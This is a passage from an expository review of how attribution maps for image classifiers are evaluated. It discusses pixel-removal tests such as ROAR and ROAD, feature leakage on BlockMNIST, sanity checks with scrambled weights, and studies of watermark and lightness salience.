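- **Expected Gradients** averages Integrated Gradients over many training images, which serve as references.

Gevaert and colleagues suggest that the split comes from the maps' resolution. Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse grid and KernelSHAP scores whole regions, while the other three methods score individual pixels. Resolution can't be the whole explanation, though. In a closer comparison on ImageNet, Grad-CAM did better than DeepSHAP on most scores, but DeepSHAP did much better on a version of deletion that masks whole regions, which one might expect to favor a coarse map.

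On SVHN, however, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients all did significantly better than random on every score. The SVHN and CIFAR-10 experiments used the same image size, number of classes and type of network, so the difference in results must come from something else, such as what the pictures show.

The ranking of DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT, two closely related methods, also changed between datasets. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP had the better map for 60% to 80% of the images on most scores. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, DeepLIFT had the better map for a majority of the images on almost every score, although it needs far less computation.

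Even within a dataset, the best method varied from image to image. The researchers measured the consistency of the rankings using Krippendorff's α, which is 1 if a score ranks the methods identically for every image and 0 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Most scores ranked the methods most consistently on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. But consistency did not clearly differ between 32-pixel and 224-pixel images, so it does not fall steadily as images get larger.

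The scores themselves cause some of the trouble with large images. Sensitivity-n typically uses 100 random sets of pixels, a tiny sample of the possible sets in a large photograph. If the pixels in each set are scattered evenly, every set covers about the same share of the object, so removing any of them lowers the output by a similar amount. When Gevaert and colleagues masked random regions instead of random pixels, the results on large photographs became much less noisy.

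The study shows that results on one dataset may not hold on another, but it can't show that image complexity is the reason. The networks for photographs were also deeper than the one for digits, and some of the datasets with more complex images had many more classes. A cleaner test would be to train one type of network on the same digits against increasingly complicated backgrounds.

### Removing pixels and retraining

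Masked images are unlike any the network saw in training, and this alone may lower its output. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new ResNet-50 trained on photographs masked in the same way reached 63.53%. The masked photographs therefore still held most of the information needed to classify them, and the first network failed largely because they were unfamiliar.

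Their solution, ROAR (remove and retrain), trains new networks on the masked images:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the masked training images, and measure its accuracy on the masked test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

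The better the attribution method, the more the accuracy should fall. For comparison, the researchers also removed random pixels and pixels chosen by a Sobel filter, which finds edges without using the network. They ran these tests on ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of bird species). The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, after they removed 90% of the pixels.

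| Pixels removed according to | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random choice | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

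Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than random choice. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Like SmoothGrad, both compute gradients for several noisy copies of the image, but SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. SmoothGrad itself was no better than random choice, and often worse than a single gradient map.

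The basic methods did poorly partly because of how the researchers ranked the pixels. They used signed scores, so pixels with strongly negative gradients ranked among the least important. When they squared the scores, which ranks pixels by magnitude regardless of sign, all three basic methods did slightly better than random choice. Even with signed scores, a basic method sometimes did slightly better than random choice. With 10% of the pixels removed on Birdsnap, for example, accuracy was 58.47% for Guided Backpropagation and 60.11% for random choice.

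Hooker and colleagues used only large photographs, so their results don't show whether the same methods would have done better on simple images. Other researchers have mostly avoided ImageNet because of the computation required. Hooker's paper, *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, required training 2,700 networks, five on each of 540 modified datasets. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 training runs for eight methods, too many for ImageNet, so it used CIFAR-10.

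*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) used CIFAR-10 for the same reason. When DeepSHAP, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation chose which pixels to remove, accuracy did not fall until 70% were gone. Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation can therefore do poorly on ROAR even with small images.

### Does ROAR measure the network or the data?

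Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their comparison because it tests a map on a retrained network instead of the one the map is meant to explain. They argued that the retrained network can learn to use other parts of the image, so ROAR measures which pixels carry information about the label in the dataset, regardless of which pixels the original network used.

Retraining can make a faithful map look almost useless when a classifier relies on a spurious feature. In the cows and camels example, a faithful map for the classifier that uses only the ground would mark the ground. Removing the ground would reduce that classifier to guessing, but a new network trained on images without the ground could learn to recognise the animals, and accuracy would fall only from 95% to 92%.

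Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that accuracy may not fall if the removed information also appears elsewhere in the image. They argued that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence for a map, because it means the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. To detect repeated information, they recommended removing different fractions of the pixels and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy.

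They also used an artificial dataset to show why they considered retraining necessary. Each example had 16 numbers, only four of which carried information about the label. They removed the numbers in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 useless ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made this ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy did not fall until they had removed 75% of the numbers and started removing the informative ones.

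### Information in the shape of the mask

Even if masking removes all the useful pixels, the hole it leaves can reveal the label. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, and masking those pixels leaves a grey patch on the same side. A network retrained on the masked pictures can then get every answer right from the position of the patch, so its accuracy doesn't fall and the map scores badly.

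Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, described the problem with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the image after masking, then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third is the information the mask would add once the masked image is known. If the mask is visible in the image, as a grey patch is, the third term is zero and the second counts in full.

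Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on masks of CIFAR-10 images, without the original pixel values. With masks from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. This makes it more likely that the masks also revealed the label in Carter and colleagues' experiments.

Hooker and colleagues' results also show signs of this problem. On Food-101, networks trained on the tenth of the pixels that SmoothGrad scored highest reached 83.30% accuracy. Networks trained on the lowest-scoring tenth reached 83.14%, and those trained on a random tenth reached only about 68%. The lowest-scoring pixels include those with strongly negative gradients, which may well be informative. But both ends of the ranking preserve nearly all of the accuracy, so the positions of the pixels may be revealing the class.

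To hide the mask, Rong and colleagues fill each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6 and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If some neighbours are missing too, they solve for all the missing pixels together. They then add a little random noise so that a network can't detect the filled areas by their smoothness.

This made the results much more consistent. The researchers ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. A faithful map should do well on both tests. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

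| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Filled from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Smoothed Integrated Gradients was the best of four related methods on both tests when the removed pixels were filled in, but the worst on one test and the best on the other when they were replaced with a fixed colour. ROAR may therefore have scored some smoothed maps too low because their masks revealed the class.

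Retraining also made little difference to the rankings once the pixels were filled in, so Rong and colleagues dropped it and called the resulting method ROAD (remove and debias). ROAD took about half a minute to evaluate one attribution method on CIFAR-10, while ROAR took over an hour. This speed makes tests on large photographs far more practical. The researchers report that their results on Food-101 support those on CIFAR-10.

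Filling removed pixels from their neighbours hardly changes a smooth background such as a clear sky, a drawback it shares with a blurred reference input. A faithful map that marks the sky could therefore look unfaithful.

Removal tests may also favour smooth maps. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, Grad-CAM did slightly better on ROAR than InputIBA, the more detailed method that the paper introduces. Blurring InputIBA's maps eliminated the difference. Blurring a map adds no information about the network, so the improvement must come from how the test works. For example, a retrained network can recover scattered missing pixels from their neighbours more easily than it can fill a solid hole.

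### Comparing the highest and lowest pixels

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested plain gradients by comparing the two ends of the ranking directly. All three had also worked on the earlier experiment with digits joined to photographs. They trained one network on images that showed only the k% of pixels with the largest gradients, ignoring sign, and another on images that showed only the k% with the smallest:

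DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

A positive value means that the pixels with large gradients are more informative. Random maps would have a value of about zero.

| Dataset | Network | DiffROAR for plain gradients |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Fully connected, two hidden layers | Positive |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected, two hidden layers | About the same as random maps for most k |
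| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | Negative for k below 40% |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet18 | Negative for k below 40% |

ImageNet-10 consists of 80,000 ImageNet photographs sorted into ten broad classes. On this dataset and on CIFAR-10, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest.

The type of network changes between the second and third rows of the table, so richer images may not be why gradients fail on some datasets. The rows that share a type of network don't support that explanation. Gradients did better on SVHN, which has real backgrounds, than on Fashion-MNIST, where the background is empty. They also failed in much the same way on the tiny images of CIFAR-10 and the larger photographs of ImageNet-10.

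The results also depended on the network. Shah and colleagues tried three other convolutional networks, and DiffROAR at k = 20% was about −5 points for DenseNet121, 2 for InceptionV3 and 1 for VGG11. Robust networks had clearly positive values on all four datasets. Training a network differently can thus change the result even when the images are equally complex.

DiffROAR has some of the same weaknesses as ROAR. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes the retrained networks learn the same features as the original. They also argue that the choice of masking value doesn't matter, because they mask every image the same way and got the same results on CIFAR-10 when they replaced pixels with noise instead of zeros. But the masks for the top and bottom pixels have different shapes, and one may reveal more about the class than the other.

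### Digits that change position

To avoid these problems, Shah and colleagues built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew which part of each image mattered. Each image has two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a square pattern of lines that is the same for both classes. The digit is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

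The networks trained on these images reached 99.99% accuracy. Blanking out the block with the pattern left almost every prediction unchanged, so the networks were relying on the digit. But the gradient maps highlighted both blocks.

The researchers called this feature leakage, meaning that a map for one image also highlights places where the important feature appears in other images. To test this explanation, they made a second version, BlockMNIST-Top, in which the digit is always at the top. The gradient maps then highlighted the digit and left the pattern almost blank.

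A simple network shows how leakage can happen. Suppose it applies the same set of weights to the pixels in the top and bottom blocks and adds the two weighted sums, so that it could recognise a digit in either place. The gradient of the output with respect to each pixel is that pixel's weight, so the map has the same pattern of weights in both blocks, wherever the digit is.

More flexible networks could avoid this, but Shah and colleagues proved that they don't necessarily do so. In their simplified dataset, each image has d blocks. One of the first d/2 blocks contains the signal that determines the class, and all the others contain only weak noise. They showed that an extremely wide network with one hidden layer can separate the classes by the widest possible margin while its gradient is equally large in all d/2 blocks where the signal could be and zero in the rest.

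With ten blocks, such a map spreads its scores equally over five, so the block with the signal gets only a fifth of the total. In networks with 10,000 hidden units trained on this dataset, the gradients behaved as the theory predicted. Robust training made the maps highlight only the block with the signal.

The gradient is correct even when leakage occurs. Drawing a digit over the pattern could well change the prediction, so the output is sensitive to those pixels. Leakage misleads readers who take the map to show what the network used in this image. For instance, if some photographs in a dataset have a watermark in the corner, a gradient map might highlight the corner of a photograph that has none.

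Integrated Gradients, LRP, Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion had the same problem. They all highlighted both blocks on BlockMNIST, but only the digit on BlockMNIST-Top. The occlusion result is surprising because occlusion measures how the model's output changes when part of the image is covered. However, the researchers checked only whether blanking the pattern changed the predicted class. Blanking it may have changed the logits slightly, and the occlusion maps could be showing that change correctly.

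Gradients can therefore fail on plain handwritten digits when the position of the digit varies. In ordinary MNIST, every digit is in the centre, so a map can look right because the important pixels are in roughly the same place in every image. The position of objects varies much more in photographs, which is a reason to expect worse maps on them, independent of the number of pixels or the amount of detail.

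Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, complained in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023) that researchers too often test interpretability tools on toy problems. Nearly every method passes on MNIST, which supports his complaint. But BlockMNIST, also a toy problem, exposed a fault that would be hard to establish with photographs, because nobody knows exactly which pixels a network uses to recognise a cow. Simple images can make good tests if they include the difficulty being studied, such as a changing position, and if researchers know the right answer.

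### Comparing methods at the same layer

Two methods can also score differently under pixel removal because they explain different parts of the network. Grad-CAM normally explains only how the output depends on the last convolutional layer, while gradients and Integrated Gradients trace the output back to the pixels, which is harder. Rao, Böhle and Schiele therefore compared methods at the same layers of two ImageNet networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*.

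They avoided removing pixels by joining four photographs of different classes in a two-by-two grid. For each class, they measured how much of the positive score fell on the right photograph:

localisation = positive score inside the right photograph / positive score in the whole grid

A map that spread its attribution evenly would score 0.25. At the input pixels, gradient-based methods did little better. At the last convolutional layer, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did about as well as Grad-CAM, which did badly at early layers. The results on CIFAR-10 were similar, so the difference between the methods does not depend on large photographs.

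Some low scores in this test may be undeserved. If the grid contains a dog and a wolf, the network may really use parts of the wolf as evidence for the dog. To rule this out, Rao and colleagues modified the networks so that each output could depend on only one of the four photographs, which made any attribution to the other three certainly wrong. They also put the same class in two opposite corners to see whether the methods would highlight an object that could not have affected the output.

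Gradient-based methods passed this test almost perfectly, because the gradient for a disconnected photograph is zero. But Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the same class, because it averages the gradients over the whole grid and so loses the information about which photograph they came from. Grad-CAM was therefore better at finding the right object in an ordinary grid but worse at showing that an object had no influence.

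Blurring the maps removed much of the remaining difference. On VGG11, a blurred Integrated Gradients map of the input pixels located the right photograph better than Grad-CAM did at the last layer. Blurring also improved gradient times input on VGG11, but not on ResNet18. The likely cause is batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training. The ordinary VGG11 lacks this step, and when the researchers tested a version that had it on the same images, blurring no longer gave a consistent improvement.

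### Removing patches from a vision transformer

The choice of masking value still affects results on current networks. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested seven attribution methods on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. Patches were removed in four ways. Three replaced them with a value that was either far darker than anything in the scans ("black"), far brighter ("white"), or equal to the lowest brightness in the same scan. The fourth, attention masking, stops the transformer from using the patches, so they don't need to be replaced.

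The table shows deletion scores for some of the methods, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout adds gradients to attention rollout to make the map specific to one class. HiResCAM is the Grad-CAM variant mentioned earlier.

| Method | Black | White | Lowest brightness | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
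| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, even the best methods hardly differed from a random order, and HiResCAM was slightly worse than random. The black patches were so unlike real tissue that they probably disrupted the prediction wherever they were. With attention masking, all three methods were clearly better than random. So the same maps of the same network could look nearly useless or fairly good, depending on how the researchers removed the patches.

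Poolpol and colleagues also report that the ranking of the methods changed with the type of removal. The evidence is weaker for the highest-ranked methods. Gradient Attention Rollout came first with black patches and Grad-CAM with white ones, but their 95% confidence intervals overlap under all four types of removal, so the change could be due to chance. The test set had only 116 scans, and the network classified 57% of them correctly. Faithfulness can still be tested at this accuracy, since a map should match what a network uses even when the network is wrong, but the results may not carry over to better classifiers.

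## Whether an attribution map reflects the model or only the image

Besides removing pixels from an image, researchers can test an attribution map by changing the network and checking whether the map for the same image changes. If the map for a photograph of a bird looks the same after the network has lost everything it learned, the map can't show what the network learned about birds.

### Scrambled weights and shuffled labels

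Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two checks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first scrambles the weights of a trained network:

1. Compute the map for an image.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Do the same to the layer below, and continue until the whole network is random.

The second check shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it correctly predicts more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network can only have memorised the labels, and it does no better than guessing on test images. Its maps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

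The researchers compared maps mainly by rank correlation, using both signed scores and absolute values. They scrambled the weights of Inception v3 for ImageNet and of two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They shuffled labels only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

| Method | Scrambled weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
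| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into pieces |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Signs change, outline of the object remains | Signs change, outline of the object remains |
| Guided Backpropagation | No change | Some change, but most of the digit still has positive scores |

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, also failed. The failures with scrambled weights occurred on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and ImageNet, so image complexity did not cause them.

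Adebayo and colleagues also tried Guided Backpropagation on a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays. Its maps for the trained network and for one with random weights were nearly indistinguishable. A radiologist shown either map could easily conclude that the network was using the right bones.

### Comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks where an image's brightness changes sharply. It uses no network and no training data, so it can't explain a prediction. But for photographs of a bird, an ear of corn and a terrier, its output looked strikingly similar to several of the attribution maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation. An edge detector finds the outline of a bird, and people expect a bird classifier to use that outline, so a sensible-looking map is weak evidence that the attribution method works.

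The structure of a convolutional network helps explain the resemblance. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one 3-by-3-pixel filter over the image, passes the results through ReLU units and adds them up. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLU units are active. In a uniform area, they are all active or all inactive, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, and so does the gradient, even if the filter is random.

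Some methods multiply by the image, which is another reason their maps show its outlines. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied ImageNet photographs by random numbers instead of gradients, the results still resembled one another, because the photograph dominated the product.

### Black pixels and missing signs

Whether Integrated Gradients passed the test depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the attributions. Its maps for scrambled networks still correlated highly with the originals when only absolute values were compared, but with signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

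Two of the method's inventors, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), explained the high correlation in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, their reply to an early version of the work. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and black pixels always score zero when the reference input is black, so any two maps of the same image agree on most pixels. In a simulation, two lists of random positive numbers had a rank correlation above 0.8 after the same half of the entries was set to zero in both.

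Leaving out the black pixels lowered the correlation between the original and scrambled networks' scores to about 0.4, roughly the correlation produced by multiplying the same digit by two sets of random numbers. Scrambling the network also moved the sum of the scores toward zero, but stretching each image's scores to the full range of brightness hides this change.

So the empty background of MNIST made Integrated Gradients look worse than it was. But black pixels can't explain the whole result, since the outline of the bird also remained visible in maps of ImageNet photographs. If a map shows only absolute values, as many do, a person can still mistake the map of a random network for a real explanation.

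### Does the task decide the result?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) raised a more basic objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, that the maps for a trained network and a random one can look alike even if the attribution method reflects each network perfectly. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for the trained network marks the digit. The random network has nothing else to respond to, so its map may mark the digit too. ImageNet photographs often have a single object in the centre, so they may have the same problem.

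The researchers therefore designed three tasks in which a trained network should use something different from a random one:

- **Half digits:** They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits, and the network had to tell whole digits from cut ones.
- **Added shapes:** They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network had to name the digit and another the shape, and both reached 99% accuracy.
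- **Paired photographs:** They placed two small ImageNet pictures together in random order, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only the espresso determined the label. A ResNet18 reached about 77% accuracy.

Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed on all three tasks. In the second task, the maps marked the digit for one network and the shape for the other. Yona and Greenfeld agreed that nobody should explain a network with a method whose output doesn't depend on it, but they concluded that the check, done properly, may be too easy to pass to distinguish good methods from bad ones.

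Their results refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model. However, they showed example maps and did not measure similarity over a whole dataset. The maps for paired photographs also fit poorly with Shah and colleagues' findings on BlockMNIST, where the digit's position varied too and both methods highlighted the irrelevant block as well as the digit.

The task also can't fully explain the original failures, because gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change for the same networks and images. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves the backward pass unmodified was sensitive to scrambled weights. A narrower version of the original conclusion therefore still holds. On ordinary pictures of one object, a Guided Backpropagation map can look the same whatever the network has learned,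 so it is poor evidence that the network uses the object.

### Noise passes the check

Plain gradients may pass partly because their maps are noisy. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that maps of pure random noise get almost the best possible score, because two such maps are never alike. A larger change after scrambling therefore does not prove that a method is better.

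Scrambling the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers hardly respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above can't make the lake important, and a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after the scrambling. Parts of the image that produce strong activations will also tend to stay important. Suppose two regions have equally many activations, but those in one are ten times as strong. By Binder and colleagues' formula, if the strong region's contribution to a randomly weighted unit is positive, the weak region's contribution has only about a 3% chance of exceeding it.

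They also found that Guided Backpropagation did much better than gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The test replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each photograph with blurred copies. The result is weaker support than it seems, because blurring changes a patch full of edges more than a smooth one, so an edge detector might also do well.

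Binder and colleagues recommend using the check only as a pass-or-fail test. It still catches some failures. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that, for one variant of LRP, maps from before and after scrambling the last three layers of a VGG16 had a rank correlation of about 1.00. But Sarpong and Commey note that a method can pass both of the original checks and still be uninformative.

### The same prediction with a different map

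A map can also change when the prediction doesn't. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on MNIST with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that black became −1 and white became 0. To compensate, they adjusted the constant term b of each unit in the first layer:

b₂ = b₁ − w · m

where w contains the unit's weights and m is the shift, here −1 for every pixel. Everything after that step is identical, so both networks give the same output for every digit and have the same gradients.

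A network with two input pixels shows the effect on gradient times input. Suppose the network computes f = 2x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is on a white stroke and x₂ is on the black background.

| | Pixel values | Constant term | Output | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 0 | 0 | 2 | 2, 0 |
| Shifted | 0, −1 | 3 | 2 | 0, −1 |

The stroke loses its score and the background gains one, although the prediction has not changed. In the experiment, the maps from gradient times input and basic LRP changed this way. Gradient and Guided Backpropagation maps stayed the same. Integrated Gradients maps changed when the reference image was all zeros, but not when it was filled with the darkest value in each version of the data.

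Kindermans and colleagues could also control what the maps showed. Instead of a constant, they added a pattern of checkered boxes to every image and adjusted the network to cancel it. The boxes then appeared in the maps, including those from Integrated Gradients with a black reference. Adding the same boxes to the reference would have restored the original maps, but in practice someone has to know that the correction is needed.

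This matters outside MNIST too. Two teams could train equivalent classifiers and get different maps only because one encoded black as 0 and the other encoded the average colour as 0.

### Suppressors

Even a map that correctly shows what a network uses can mislead people about spurious features, because the network may use suppressors. A suppressor carries no information about the label but helps the network remove noise from a feature that does.

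Suppose a network has to estimate the natural brightness of a cow's hide, y, from a photograph. The lighting adds an amount z, which is unrelated to y. The hide in the photograph has brightness a = y + z, and a grey rock beside the cow has brightness b = z. The best estimate is

a − b = (y + z) − z = y

If y is 1 and z is 5, then a is 6 and b is 5, so gradient times input gives the hide a score of 6 and the rock a score of −5. But the rock's brightness carries no information about the hide. If y and z have equal variance, a has a correlation of 0.71 with y, and b has a correlation of 0.

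These scores are faithful, since the network uses the rock. Masking it would raise the output from 1 to 6, so the rock would also rank as important in a removal test. But someone who saw the rock highlighted might conclude that the network had learned a false link between rocks and pale cows, and try to correct a network that was working well.

A translucent watermark can act the same way. If it covers part of a dog, a network may detect the watermark to subtract it from the fur, even if watermarks are equally common on dogs and cats. Researchers have to control how often the watermark appears with each label to test whether attribution maps can distinguish this case from reliance on the watermark as a spurious feature.

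### Cats, dogs and a watermark

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, did this with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels. They made three versions of the dataset with a pale, translucent logo and text near the top:

- **Confounded:** The watermark is on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats.
- **Balanced:** It is on half of the images of each animal.
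- **No watermark:** It is on none of the images.

For each version, they trained a standard convolutional network from five random starting points on each of five random splits of the data. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen dog a higher score for "dog" than a randomly chosen cat (50% for random guessing).

| Training images | Confounded test images | Balanced test images | Test images without watermark |
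|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.32 | 78.98 | 86.32 |
| Balanced | 88.68 | 88.59 | 89.24 |
| No watermark | 84.73 | 87.09 | 89.77 |

The networks trained on confounded images relied on the watermark, since their AUROC fell from 92% to 79% when it no longer predicted the label. The fall was smaller on images without a watermark, probably because its absence affected cats and dogs alike and so changed their ranking less. Networks trained on balanced images did about equally well on all three test sets.

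The researchers then made two copies of each test image, one with the watermark and one without, and computed attribution maps for both. Their measure was the relative importance of the watermark:

RIW = (average absolute score of the watermark's pixels) / (average absolute score of all pixels)

A value of 2 means that a pixel in the watermark's area gets twice the average score. Clark and colleagues considered five hypotheses about when this would happen.

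| Hypothesis | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Informativeness | RIW is much higher for networks trained on confounded images than for the others |
| Suppression | RIW is also high for networks trained on balanced images, but not for those trained without watermarks |
| Outliers | RIW is high mainly for networks that never saw a watermark in training |
| Salience | RIW is high whenever the test image has a watermark, whatever the training |
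| Null | None of these explains the maps, or several do together |

They tested five attribution methods: Integrated Gradients, Deconvolution (the Deconvnet method), Gradient SHAP, LRP-ε and LRP-αβ. Gradient SHAP averages gradients at random points between the image and a reference. LRP-ε uses the ε rule, and LRP-αβ treats positive and negative contributions separately. For comparison, they also calculated RIW for an edge detector and for the image's pixel values. The table gives the averages for dogs.

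| Method | Without watermark, confounded training | With watermark, confounded training | With watermark, balanced training | With watermark, no-watermark training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.04 | 1.36 | 1.21 | 1.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.11 | 1.80 | 1.64 | 2.31 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.11 | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.26 |
| LRP-ε | 1.15 | 1.84 | 1.65 | 2.17 |
| LRP-αβ | 1.00 | 1.94 | 1.62 | 2.87 |
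| Edge detector | 1.05 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Pixel values | 0.98 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The results fit the salience hypothesis best. Whether the test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in RIW (measured by R²), depending on the method. Whether the network was trained on confounded or balanced images explained only 2% or 3%. Scores were highest for the networks trained without watermarks, which therefore could not have learned to associate the watermark with dogs. Placing the watermark at random positions gave similar results.

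These figures somewhat understate the effect of training. Clark and colleagues calculated them from images with and without the watermark together, so the large difference between the two kinds of image accounts for most of the variation. With LRP-αβ, adding the watermark to an image of a dog raised RIW by 0.93 for the networks that relied on the watermark, 43% more than the 0.65 for those trained on balanced images. With Integrated Gradients, the difference was only 15%.

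Even so, a developer usually has no second network for comparison. A map with an RIW of 1.8 looks much like one with an RIW of 1.6, and the watermark would stand out in either. Clark and colleagues see the same problem in the well-known case of the horse classifier, which did rely on a copyright tag. They argue that a map might have highlighted the tag even if the classifier had ignored it.

### Bright pixels and lightness

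Watermarks are bright and have sharp edges. To separate the two properties, the researchers reversed the colour code, so that high numbers represented dark pixels, and retrained the networks. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed almost identically. The AUROC for confounded training again fell from 92% to 78%.

But many of the maps reversed. With Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now lowered RIW. Integrated Gradients did the same for networks trained on confounded or balanced images and showed no clear shift for the rest. These three methods multiply by the pixel values or by their difference from a reference, and the bright watermark now had values close to zero. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark higher scores, which suggests that these two methods respond more to its edges.

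On MNIST, an attribution method that mostly followed brightness would look right on almost every image, because the digit is both the brightest part of the image and the part that determines the label.

In a second study, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of whole photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They used 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, and split each picture's colours into hue, lightness and saturation. For the confounded dataset, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. For the balanced one, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. The third dataset had the same distribution of lightness in every picture.

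Networks trained on the confounded pictures relied heavily on lightness. Their AUROC was 96.77% on similar pictures but 64.29% on balanced ones. The researchers then compared the scores for lightness values with the average score for all three kinds of value. For four of the five methods, lightness got higher scores in brightened pictures and lower scores in darkened ones, regardless of how the network was trained.

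Deconvolution was the exception. For networks trained on confounded pictures, it gave lightness slightly higher scores in both darkened and brightened pictures, and for the other networks it showed no noticeable difference. A good explanation should do this, since dark and bright pictures were equally informative in the confounded dataset. But in the watermark study, Deconvolution did not distinguish confounded from balanced training well.

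### How far these results reach

The use of absolute values is probably the most serious limitation. In the confounded dataset, the watermark should consistently raise the score for "dog", while in the balanced one it should not favour either animal. Signed scores might have shown this difference, just as the signs of Integrated Gradients scores distinguished trained networks from scrambled ones. Clark and colleagues removed the signs because they wanted a measure of importance that did not depend on a class.

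A high score for the watermark may also be faithful to the network. The networks trained without watermarks did worse when some test images had one, with an AUROC of 87.09% instead of 89.77%, so the watermark affected their outputs. RIW doesn't measure how much the output changed for each image. The study therefore shows that a highlighted watermark is poor evidence that the network learned to associate it with the label, but not that the network ignored the watermark.

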